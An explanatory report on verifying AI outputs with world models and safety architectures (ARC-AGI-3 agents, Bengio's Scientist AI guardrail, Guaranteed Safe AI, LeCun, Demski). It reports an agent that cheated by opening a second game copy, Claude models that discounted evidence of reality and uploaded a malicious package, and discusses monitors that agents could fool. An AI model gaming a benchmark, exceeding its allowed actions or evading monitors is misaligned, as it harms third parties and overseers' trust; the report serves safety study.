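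When two current sources disagree, a system can prefer the more authoritative one or report the disagreement. Reporting it is safer if experts are divided. Search results may also include text that someone has planted to mislead the model.

Checking claims one by one can also miss what an answer implies. Cringely, who co-founded a company that sells a remedy, describes paragraphs in which every sentence is true but the whole is a lie. Willison points out that someone reading a long research report written by an AI tool can follow up its references, but can't easily spot an important fact that the tool's searches never found. If the legal assistant accurately describes three decisions in the client's favour but leaves out a later one against him, the client gets bad advice even though every claim passes the check.

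A checker has no source to retrieve for the assistant's prediction that the dispute will settle, so it can only verify the figures the prediction is based on, such as how many similar disputes have settled.

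## Can a model of the world serve as the check?

A system can't look up what will happen if an agent deletes a file or a driver turns left at the next corner. To check a claim about the outcome in advance, it needs a world model, which predicts the result of an action in a given situation. A network may have learned one implicitly, as regularities in its weights that nobody can read directly. An explicit world model is a separate program or simulator that people can inspect and test.

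### Good directions from a bad map

The first evidence that language models learn world models came from board games. In 2022, Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on chess transcripts, and in 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues did the same with Othello. The networks saw only lists of moves, but nearly all the moves they predicted were legal. Li's group also trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and used them to recover the positions of the pieces. Several groups argued that the Othello network used this internal representation of the board to choose its moves. A later analysis by the LessWrong user jylin04 and others found that the network's world model was fragmented.

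Legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only if the column is full.

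Vafa and colleagues therefore test what a model allows several steps later. If two sequences lead to the same situation, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, the sets of continuations it allows should differ.

The researchers tried this on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes from the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained three networks to predict the next direction, one on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes under varying traffic, and one on random walks through the city.

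The network trained on shortest routes did very well by the usual measures. For pairs of places it had not seen together, it found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Almost all of its turns were legal, and a probe could recover the current intersection 91% of the time. But it scored only 10% on recognizing that two routes had led to the same situation, and 20% on finding the continuations that distinguish different situations. The network trained on random walks scored 50% and 100% on the same two tests.

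The researchers also drew the street map that the random-walk network's directions implied, adding a false street only when they could not fit a route onto the real ones. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To test whether a few random slips could explain this, they put errors into correct routes at the rate the network made them. The resulting street map was much closer to Manhattan's real one.

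Then they added detours. At each turn, with a certain probability, they replaced the network's direction with a random legal one. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Network trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes, varying traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

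The shortest routes in the training data have about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance of a detour at every turn means that roughly a third of trips include one. The first network failed on 31% of trips, so it apparently failed on most trips with a detour.

The random-walk network handled most detours even though its map was also incoherent, so a model can fail these tests and still be useful. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on synthetic games handled unexpected moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Good players avoid most legal moves, so a network that sees only their games has trouble telling an illegal move from a bad one.

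### Searching for an illegal move

The tests by Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the network gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that any such threshold is arbitrary. They call a network sound if it responds to every legal sequence of moves with a legal move, and they look for a counterexample, since a single illegal response proves the network unsound.

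They trained 24 small networks on chess, using four training methods and six collections of games, three of random games and three of games played by people or chess engines. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

An adversary that made only legal moves then played white against each network from 1,000 different openings. The strongest version chose, from all legal moves, the one after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Against every network trained on random games, it forced the network into an illegal move in at least 97% of games.

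A network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess seemed much safer when games started from openings in its training data, with the adversary succeeding in just under 40% of them. When the researchers started from random legal positions instead, the success rate rose to 67% after 20 random moves and 86% after 60. The network had looked reliable because its moves tended to lead to familiar positions, but a checker has to work on unfamiliar ones too.

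Balogh and Jelasity also found that the probe and the network's choice of move seemed to rely on separate parts of the internal activity. One of their attacks, designed to make the probe misread the board, produced an illegal move in about 60 of the 1,000 games against the Lichess network. Only 19% of those moves were legal on the board that the probe recovered from the network's internal activity, so an ordinary chess program could have used that board to reject the other 81%.

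This suggests that a system checking its answer against an implicit world model would have to read the model separately from the answer, so that the same error doesn't affect both, and that the model would have to remain accurate in unfamiliar situations and under attack. None of the 24 networks was sound. Training the probe also required the correct position for every game, which an ordinary program can track without a network. An implicit model is more attractive where nobody can write down the rules, such as how a customer will react to an email, but it is also harder to test in those cases.

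### Writing the world model as a program

Where a situation does have exact rules, a language model can write them as a program. Suppose an agent is playing an unfamiliar game on a row of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. It starts at 0 and has to reach 5, and cell 3 is dark. On an earlier level, it learned that "right" moves one cell and "jump" moves two, so it writes:

```
def next_cell(cell, action):
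    return cell + {"right": 1, "jump": 2}[action]
```

The agent presses "right" three times. It moves to 1, then to 2, and then stays at 2. When it replays these moves in the program, the third prediction is 3, which is wrong. It changes the program so that nothing can land on a dark cell:

```
DARK = {3}

def next_cell(cell, action):
    target = cell + {"right": 1, "jump": 2}[action]
    return cell if target in DARK else target
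```

All three predictions now match. The agent can search for a plan inside the program without using moves in the game. In the program, "right" does nothing from cell 2, but "jump" leads to 4, and "right" then leads to 5. But the agent has never seen a jump over a dark cell, so it jumps and compares the result with the prediction. If it is still at 2, it abandons the plan and repairs the program again.

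If the rules involve no chance, this replay test is complete but not sound, since a wrong program may happen to fit the moves so far. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, show how much a short record can leave open. In one game, a bar of 64 cells shows how much is left of a hidden budget of M moves. After n moves, the number of lit cells is

64 × (M − n)/M, rounded to the nearest whole number

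The true budget is 50 moves. After one move the bar shows 63 cells, which fits any budget from 43 to 127. After two it shows 61, which narrows the range to 43 to 51.

That game belongs to ARC-AGI-3, the set of games with unstated rules that Aioanei and colleagues used to study untested assumptions. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) built an agent for these games around the write, test, repair and plan loop. The agent, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote programs to represent the rules, redraw the screen and find plans. It was instructed to replay all its earlier attempts after every change and compare the predicted screens with the real ones, and to replace special cases with simpler general rules. Another program carried out plans one move at a time and stopped at the first wrong prediction. The agent could bypass this program and play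 directly, so the check could not prevent it from making a move.

The benchmark scores a completed level as 100 × (h/a)², up to a cap, where h is a typical number of moves for a person and a is the agent's number. An agent that needs twice as many moves as a person scores 25. Later levels count for more. Rodionov's agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5, compared with 8 games and 41.29% with the older GPT-5.4. In an earlier version of the experiment, an agent appears to have opened a second copy of the game and tried out moves there. The copy gave the agent a perfect world model, but using it was cheating, and Rodionov blocked it.

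A program also avoids the errors that build up when a language model predicts one step after another. If each step independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, only about 36% of 20-step predictions are correct throughout. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on three small simulations with known rules, such as a hospital queue. The programs were exact in all 24 test runs of 20 steps. A language model predicting each step completed none of its 24 runs correctly, and in the plotted example, its first error came at step 2.3 on average. The study used small models that run on consumer hardware, so a leading model would probably predict more steps before its first error.

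"Verified" in their title means something weaker than mathematically proved. Their system accepts a program if it runs without breaking stated conditions, such as that a queue never has a negative length. A second model can also compare the program with the rules. When a weak model wrote the programs, the system accepted all of them, although none got all the rules right.

Schwoebel and colleagues mainly use these programs to produce training examples. A model trained on 128 small worlds correctly answered 40% of questions about unseen worlds, compared with 6% when the training answers were corrupted. A program with a wrong rule would corrupt the training answers in much the same way.

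### ARC-AGI-3 scores from March to November 2026

ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, bases its official results on 55 games that it keeps semi-private. In its standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Lehmann and colleagues list the successive best scores in this setup, starting with the benchmark's launch in March:

| Model | Standard setup |
|---|---|
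| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

Opus 4.8 was still the best of the models released by June, so almost all of the rise came in the second half of the year. The last figure was the highest on the leaderboard on 22 November.

Since September, ARC Prize has also reported scores from a setup adapted to each provider's models. The setup keeps a model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With it, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, GPT-6.2 Sol 97.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%.

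Much of the difference between the setups comes from memory. The Decoder says GPT-5.6 Sol scored low because it lost its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that even with its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, compared with 35.2% in the standard one.

Astra's notes contained a compact symbolic model of each game. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way the player faced. When ARC Prize separately gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote a solver for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote a program to compare its predictions with what it saw. The smaller model that Aioanei and colleagues studied had almost never made this comparison in code.

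### How much of the gain came from explicit world models?

Astra's notes don't show whether it would have done worse without a world model. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing four versions of an agent. The first had to describe the game's rules in words. The second also had to maintain a program, the third was also prompted to simplify that program, and the fourth also had to test it against every recorded screen. All four were free to run code. The table shows their scores on the 25 public games.

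| Model and reasoning effort | Words | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program without a test lowered the score in three of the four rows. The tested version always scored highest, beating the version that used words by 2 to 13 points, but it used roughly two to three times as many tokens, weighted by price. It also received ready-made templates and tools, so testing may not account for the whole gain. Using a better model with more reasoning made a larger difference, raising the average score of the four versions from 34 to 73. In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the version that used words completed every level and scored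 96, compared with 98.8 for the tested version.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) also instructed its agents to maintain a program and compare the program's predictions with each new screen. The agents scored 50.2% with GPT-5.5, and Lehmann and colleagues list 85.1% for the same system with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Lehmann and colleagues' own system, Tycho, shows how much support other than a world model can contribute. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.8 on the public games in the standard setup. With Tycho's organized records, memory and coding tools, but no required world model, it scored 79.1. The best version with a world model scored 88.5. So the setup with no required world model achieved about 74 of the 84 points gained, though the runs also differed in other ways, such as reasoning effort.

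They compared three ways of maintaining the program, with one run of each:

| Who maintains the program | Score | Predictions that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.1 | – |
| The playing agent | 85.4 | 13.9% |
| A separate builder, when the agent asks | 88.5 | 16.2% |
| A separate builder, automatically after errors | 83.1 | 88.1% |

The most accurate programs led to the lowest of the three scores. Automatic repair used a lot of computation, and five games ended because they reached the limit on calls to the model. An agent with an accurate program can also pursue the wrong goal. In one game, the builder exactly reproduced how a gripper and blocks moved but could only guess what counted as winning. The agent carried out long plans towards several wrong goals and completed no level in 314 moves.

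In a more successful case, the program predicted that the player could safely enter a guard's cell because the guard would move away. The player survived, but only because contact destroyed the guard. The builder corrected the rule, confirmed that the program now reproduced all 168 recorded changes, and found a 12-move route that the agent followed to the goal.

By November, the choice of version made little difference to the score. With four current models, every version of Tycho averaged at least 98.7 on the public games. An explicit world model still reduced the number of moves, by 2% to 6% for the two GPT-6.2 models. The two Claude models almost never built one themselves. When the system built one automatically, they needed 6% to 14% fewer moves, at about three times the cost.

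Explicit world models have therefore shown a fairly small benefit, mostly in systems that test them. All these comparisons use public games older than the newest models, so those models may have encountered the games in training. The comparisons also measure how well an agent plays. An agent that gets a result it didn't predict loses a few moves in a game, but a system that controls machinery might need to treat such a result as a warning to prevent an accident.

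### Predicting an outcome before acting

Most software that agents use has no short set of rules that a model could write down, so a developer can use a language model as the simulator instead. For example, the simulator is given a web page and a proposed click, and it describes the page that should appear next. The agent proposes several actions, the simulator predicts the result of each, and a judge selects one or rejects them all.

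*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, cites a study in which trained simulators predicted single steps with about 99% accuracy in structured text worlds, such as simulated household tasks. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is correct falls to about 82% after 20 steps and 37% after 100. Web pages are long, and a click usually changes only a small part, so some simulators predict just the change. In one study, short descriptions of the change were about as useful as whole pages for choosing the next action, but they became unreliable fastest as plans got longer. It is therefore safer to screen one action, carry it out and look at the real result before screening the next.

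High average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 proposed actions would destroy data. A simulator that always predicts the data will survive would be right 99.5% of the time, but it would never stop a destructive action. To evaluate a simulator as a check, developers need to know how many harmful actions it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks.

Predicting the effect of an action is also harder than predicting what will happen anyway. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, tested both with Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations trade, form alliances and fight. The researchers saved a game, changed something such as a civilization's treasury, and ran it on both with and without the change. This gave them the actual effect to compare with each language model's prediction. They scored the predictions with

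1 − (total error in the predicted effects)/(total size of the real effects)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 points to a civilization's score and the model predicts 25, the prediction scores 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

Most of the eleven models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance. But in the main setting, nine scored below −0.3 on predicting its size, which means they would have done better by predicting no change. The models also revised their forecasts about as much after placebo changes, which had almost no real effect, as after real ones. Across all the tasks, the best model reached 29% of the estimated ceiling. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 51% when the researchers gave it tools and a manual about the game, so better information about how a world works can help a lot.

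### When a model is wrong about where it is

An agent can correctly predict the immediate result of an action and still be wrong about what kind of world it is acting in. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

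Comparing predictions with results would not necessarily have exposed this mistake, because a realistic simulation of a repository confirms an upload in the same way as the real one. An agent needs evidence that would look different in a simulation, and it has to change its mind in response. Suppose a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees something 50 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. The odds in favour of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:50. The chance that the target is real is now about one in three, so a sober system would stop and ask.

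## Can checking be built into the architecture?

Most of the checkers described so far are added to models that developers trained to predict text and then to give answers people like. Four proposals would change the design itself, so that a separate part estimates what is true or which actions are acceptable. Scientist AI comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in 2025. The others are Yann LeCun's architecture, Guaranteed Safe AI, and Abram Demski's separation of dreaming, truth and good behaviour.

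### Treating text as evidence

Bengio thinks current training gives models goals that nobody chose. Predicting human text teaches them to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding the answers people like teaches them to flatter. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of network, the Predictor, which takes a statement as input and outputs the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

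The Predictor would learn from much the same text as a chatbot, but a program would label it first, a step called contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proved theorems would count as facts. Everything else would become a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's false claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward would enter the data only as the true statement that the society's website said so in 2025.

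The Predictor then has to explain why people wrote what they did. Whenever someone claims X, the possible explanations must include that X is true, along with others such as a shared mistake. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on that text would learn to repeat the claim, while the Predictor would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

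Reports from several websites are stronger evidence when the websites investigated independently than when they copied each other. Suppose the odds that a rumour is true are 1 to 100, and a website is twice as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Reports from ten websites that investigated independently would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making the rumour about 91% likely to be true. If nine of them had copied the tenth, the odds would only double, and the probability would be about 2%.

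The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, which weighs every possible explanation by how simple it is and how well it predicts the data:

P(explanation given data) is proportional to P(explanation) × P(data given explanation)

The training objective, J, is zero if the Predictor's answers match this target on every question, and positive otherwise. There are far too many explanations to compute the target exactly, so a second component, the Explainer, suggests a few relevant statements for the Predictor to evaluate. If the question is whether the legal assistant's client will settle, the Explainer might suggest "the other side's insurer will pay". If the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 60%, and gives a settlement a probability of 90% if the insurer pays and 30% if not, the answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. The Explainer's suggestions can be misleading or even self-serving,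 as long as the Predictor judges them neutrally.

The weak point is that the Predictor's factual mode could end up estimating what careful authors would say rather than what is true. Outside mathematics and science, almost all of the data consists of things people said, so it would contain few confirmed facts about history or psychology. Bengio and colleagues reply that one underlying fact often explains many separate claims, measurements and translations more simply than a separate explanation for each would. They treat this as an assumption developers need to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor's answers stay consistent when someone rephrases or translates a statement.

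Even if the assumption holds, the Predictor can be wrong, for example when all its sources share the same error. Bengio and colleagues call it "honest" because its answers depend only on the evidence and its starting assumptions.

### No reward for consequences

A forecaster who can affect the outcome can make a prediction come true. LawZero's example is a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. Bengio and colleagues try to remove the incentive to do this with a rule called consequence invariance. Training may reward the Predictor for explaining a fixed set of records, but never for what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers may add those later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

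The rule would be hard to follow in a commercial product. A company that kept whichever version its customers preferred would be selecting Predictors for the consequences of their answers.

Formally, the rule is that swapping future outcomes which the starting assumptions treat alike must make no difference. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences its direction. Left and right are mirror images, so a Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because its starting assumptions don't favour +5 over −5. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the researchers don't analyse.

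The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. Suppose that announcing a 5% chance of a bank failing keeps customers calm, and the real chance is then 5%. Announcing 90% instead would start a run on the bank and make the real chance 90%. Either forecast would be accurate if announced. In the proposal, separate software that people can audit chooses between them by a stated criterion, such as which one causes less harm. The Predictor only answers questions of the form "if the system announced 90%, how likely would the bank be to fail?" Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

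### The guardrail

The surrounding software can also withhold an answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working. The system then asks the Predictor how likely a harm chosen by the designers would be if it released this figure, and how likely if it didn't. It compares the two with

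increase in risk = ln(odds of harm if released / odds of harm if withheld)

and withholds the answer if the result reaches a set threshold. In the example, releasing the figure leads to a 30% chance of harm. If the chance would otherwise be 1%, the odds rise about 42-fold and the increase is about 3.7. A rise from one in a million to ten in a million scores about 2.3, the same as a rise from 1% to 9%, so the formula gives weight to rare disasters.

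Many small increases can still add up. If 100 answers each raised the odds of harm by 5%, together they would multiply the odds by about 130, enough to raise a 1% risk to 57%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole deployment. A low threshold for single answers doesn't guarantee that the total stays within this limit, so developers would have to establish that separately.

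The guardrail's designers can describe the harm in ordinary language, without defining it mathematically. If the description has several plausible meanings, the Predictor's estimate should reflect all of them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Bengio said that such uncertainty would probably lead the system to reject the request.

The same method could screen the actions of other AI systems, which is LawZero's first goal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a guardrail that examines another system's actions, responses and history, and blocks what it predicts would cause harm. Bengio argues that today's monitors are either small networks that a clever agent could fool or full language models that may themselves be dishonest. He agreed with his interviewer's estimate that training an equally capable Scientist AI as a monitor would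 roughly double the computing needed, though a monitor that specializes in predicting harm might need less.

### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Training might produce a Predictor that repeatedly tells the guardrail that harmful answers are safe. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of the chosen harm above the limit for the whole deployment, compared with never answering. Their main theorem says that, at any step of training,

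P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R and C both depend on grouping all possible Predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks' weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a group. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 1,000.

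The proof is only a few lines long because the theorem assumes that C exists and the rest is a weighted average. The important question is whether C and R are small. The researchers expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards Predictors for being dangerous. They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot can gradually harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

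That number depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. If a single misconception, such as mistaking gradual manipulation for friendliness, caused all 10,000 errors, one Predictor in 100 would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the training objective barely penalizes the relevant errors. Networks tend to make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, so this seems the most doubtful step in the argument.

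Nobody can compute C or R directly. The researchers suggest training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Sampling random networks wouldn't help much, since they almost never score as well as trained ones.

The theorem also measures danger by what the ideal Bayesian posterior would predict from the training data, not by what would really happen, so a Predictor could count as safe while missing a hazard that the data doesn't reveal. Nor does the theorem cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor.

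### What LawZero has built, and what critics say

The argument is much more developed than the engineering. The safety paper specifies what contextualization must achieve, but it gives no finished algorithm and reports no experiments. In July, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not settled on a product. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

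Those products may not have the guarantees in the paper. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he wants to build a "scrappy" system first, and that the mathematics probably won't apply to it because it won't meet all the conditions. One condition is that the Predictor does not start from an existing language model, which has already learned from unlabelled text. Starting from such a model is much cheaper, though, and LawZero could at least compare the model's honesty before and after the new training. Critics worry that the full version will come too late, since frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

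Another objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it how likely each of 1,000 plans is to cure a disease, then carry out the one with the highest estimate, even if that plan involved building a dangerous agent. Bengio agrees, and intends to build agents this way. He argues that training the guardrail together with the part that proposes actions can stop that part from exploiting the guardrail's mistakes, and that the system can reject questions when it rates its own estimate as unreliable. The published theorem doesn't cover such agents.

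Critics also doubt that a system can learn what causes what if it never acts. In general, correlations can't determine the direction of cause and effect. But the training data would include the results of people's experiments, and the order of events can also help, since an effect doesn't come before its cause. Where two theories fit the evidence equally well, the Predictor is supposed to average over both and leave the choice of experiment to people. It would learn more slowly than a system that can run its own tests, but it could still work as a checker.

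The Predictor's network might also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that this is enough for safety. The later paper says the design only partly solves the problem.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

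In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI. It combines a mathematical world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a 99.9% chance that nothing unacceptable happens.

Suppose an AI system manages a hospital's backup battery and sells spare electricity. In the world model, the hospital uses at most 12 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per hour during a power cut, and 99.9% of cuts last no more than five hours. The specification requires the battery to last through at least 99.9% of cuts. The AI proposes to sell electricity until 40 kWh are left. The verifier rejects this plan because a five-hour cut could require 60 kWh. It would accept a plan to keep 60 kWh, however the AI came up with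 it.

The usual objection is that nobody can model the world well enough. For example, in a heatwave the hospital might use 15 kWh per hour and drain the battery in four hours. The proof would still be correct, but it would apply only to a hospital that uses less electricity.

Supporters of the framework reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for a range of possibilities, as long as the verifier proves that the plan is safe in all of them. If the model allows up to 20 kWh per hour, the battery must keep 100 kWh. The system can also monitor whether the hospital stays within the assumed range, and switch to a simple backup plan if it doesn't. This reply works well for a battery, but the wider the range, the less the AI can do. If the battery holds only 100 kWh, none is left to sell. For a system that gives political advice or runs a company, it is hard to imagine a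 range wide enough to trust that would still let the system do anything useful.

The specification raises a similar problem. Bengio has become sceptical of approaches that require a formula for harm. He told 80,000 Hours that such a formula is "essentially impossible" to write for domains that involve people and society. His guardrail uses a learned estimate instead of a formula, so it can't provide a proof about each decision.

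The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple set up. AI is meant to help people write world models and specifications, and to find the proofs, for uses such as running an electricity grid. A "gatekeeper" then lets an AI system act only within the limits the proofs cover. Recent progress has helped the verifier more than any other part of this plan, as Claude's proofs about software libraries show. But those proofs rely on a mathematical model of a processor, and nobody has a similarly exact model of a hospital.

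### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has long argued that predicting text one token at a time is the wrong basis for an intelligent system. In 2022, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he proposed a system that would predict the results of possible actions and choose those that best meet its objectives.

His world model doesn't predict every detail of what a camera will see. When a car drives past a tree, the exact movement of each leaf is unpredictable and irrelevant. One network, the encoder, therefore turns each observation into a list of numbers that represents the state of the scene, and another predicts the next state:

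predicted next state = predictor(encoder(observation), action)

Training compares the predicted state with the one the encoder produces from what happens next. The networks could get a perfect score by giving every scene the same numbers, so training also has to make them give different scenes different numbers. LeCun calls this design a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

Suppose a robot has to carry coffee across a room. It scores each route by adding the time in seconds to 1,000 times the chance of hitting someone, then picks the route with the lowest score. A short route takes 10 seconds with a 2% chance of a collision, so it scores 30. A longer route takes 18 seconds with a 0.1% chance and scores 19, so the robot takes it. If the robot's world model misses a child behind the sofa and puts the chance of a collision on the short route at zero, that route's score falls to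 10, and the robot chooses it instead.

The best-known demonstration is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Given a picture of the goal, it controlled arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time. This shows that planning in an abstract state space can work, but it doesn't test whether a cost can keep a robot safe, because the cost measured only the difference between the predicted state and the goal. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models further.

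LeCun says his design can be safe because the system can only minimize its cost function, and engineers can build guardrails into that function. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in 2023 that nobody knows how to write a cost function that captures what people want. Part of the function is also learned, and that part may give bad results in situations unlike those it learned from. LeCun answers that engineers will improve the guardrails gradually, as they made jet engines reliable over decades. The analogy works for robots whose failures are visible and limited, but less well for a system that could do serious harm before anyone corrected its cost function.

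The route with the lowest cost can also still be too risky. If both of the robot's routes had a 5% chance of a collision, their costs would be 60 and 68, and the robot would take the short one. To make it stop, the designers would have to set a maximum risk or include waiting among its options.

### Demski's dream, truth and good

Demski, an AI safety researcher, starts from Karpathy's remark that language models are dream machines. He thinks developers spoil the dreaming by training the same network to be truthful and well behaved. For example, a chatbot's own voice gets into the fiction it writes. In early 2025, he proposed building separate layers for dreaming, truthfulness and good behavior.

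The dream layer predicts text using labels for its author, date and other circumstances. An author's label is a vector, a list of numbers that the network learns or infers from the writing. Users could set these numbers directly, for example to blend two authors or to see how someone might have written 20 years later.

Developers would train one author, the truth layer, to know as much as possible, including how all the other authors write. They would train another author, the good layer, to be helpful, honest and harmless. The good layer would use the truth layer to work out what is good, and most users would talk only to the good layer.

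Demski would base the training for truth on logical induction, a method of giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as a price in a market where simple programs trade. If a program could keep making money from a pattern in the mistakes, the prices move until it can't. The method's mathematical guarantees are about the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

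The proposal is a sketch with no specific architecture, and readers questioned parts of it. One reader pointed out that the same person writes differently in scientific papers, blog posts and tweets, so one vector per author may not be enough. Demski suggested using the date and other labels to capture the difference. Another reader asked whether honesty belonged in the truth layer, and Demski answered that the good layer should be trained for honesty too.

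The labels resemble Bengio's contextualization, but the two proposals treat truth differently. Scientist AI's factual mode is supposed to describe the world rather than anyone's writing, while Demski's design treats truth as what an exceptionally knowledgeable author would write. He also suggests that users could choose different standards of truth, so an answer could meet the user's chosen standard and still be false.

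### Can slop derail safety research?

Demski is mainly motivated by a worry about AI-generated "slop", meaning output that looks good but doesn't hold together. When he asked models to help with his mathematical research, they gave him plausible proofs that assumed what they were meant to prove. He found that better models still made such mistakes, but the mistakes took longer to find.

Demski builds on an argument by the researcher John Wentworth that slop is more likely to bring disaster on humanity than AI systems that scheme against people. In Wentworth's scenario, a laboratory asks its models how to make a much more powerful AI safe, and they produce a convincing plan that doesn't work. The laboratory follows the plan and discovers the mistake too late. In Demski's version, the models can still be good enough to speed up AI development, because developers can quickly test whether a change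 improves a model today, but not whether it will cause trouble years later.

He concludes that safety researchers should help make AI more coherent and share their methods, even if this also makes AI more capable. In his example, someone invents a way to make a model apply what it knows in every relevant context but keeps it secret, and two years later a model persuades everyone to adopt bad safety measures. If the inventor had published the method, the model would have assessed its own proposals realistically.

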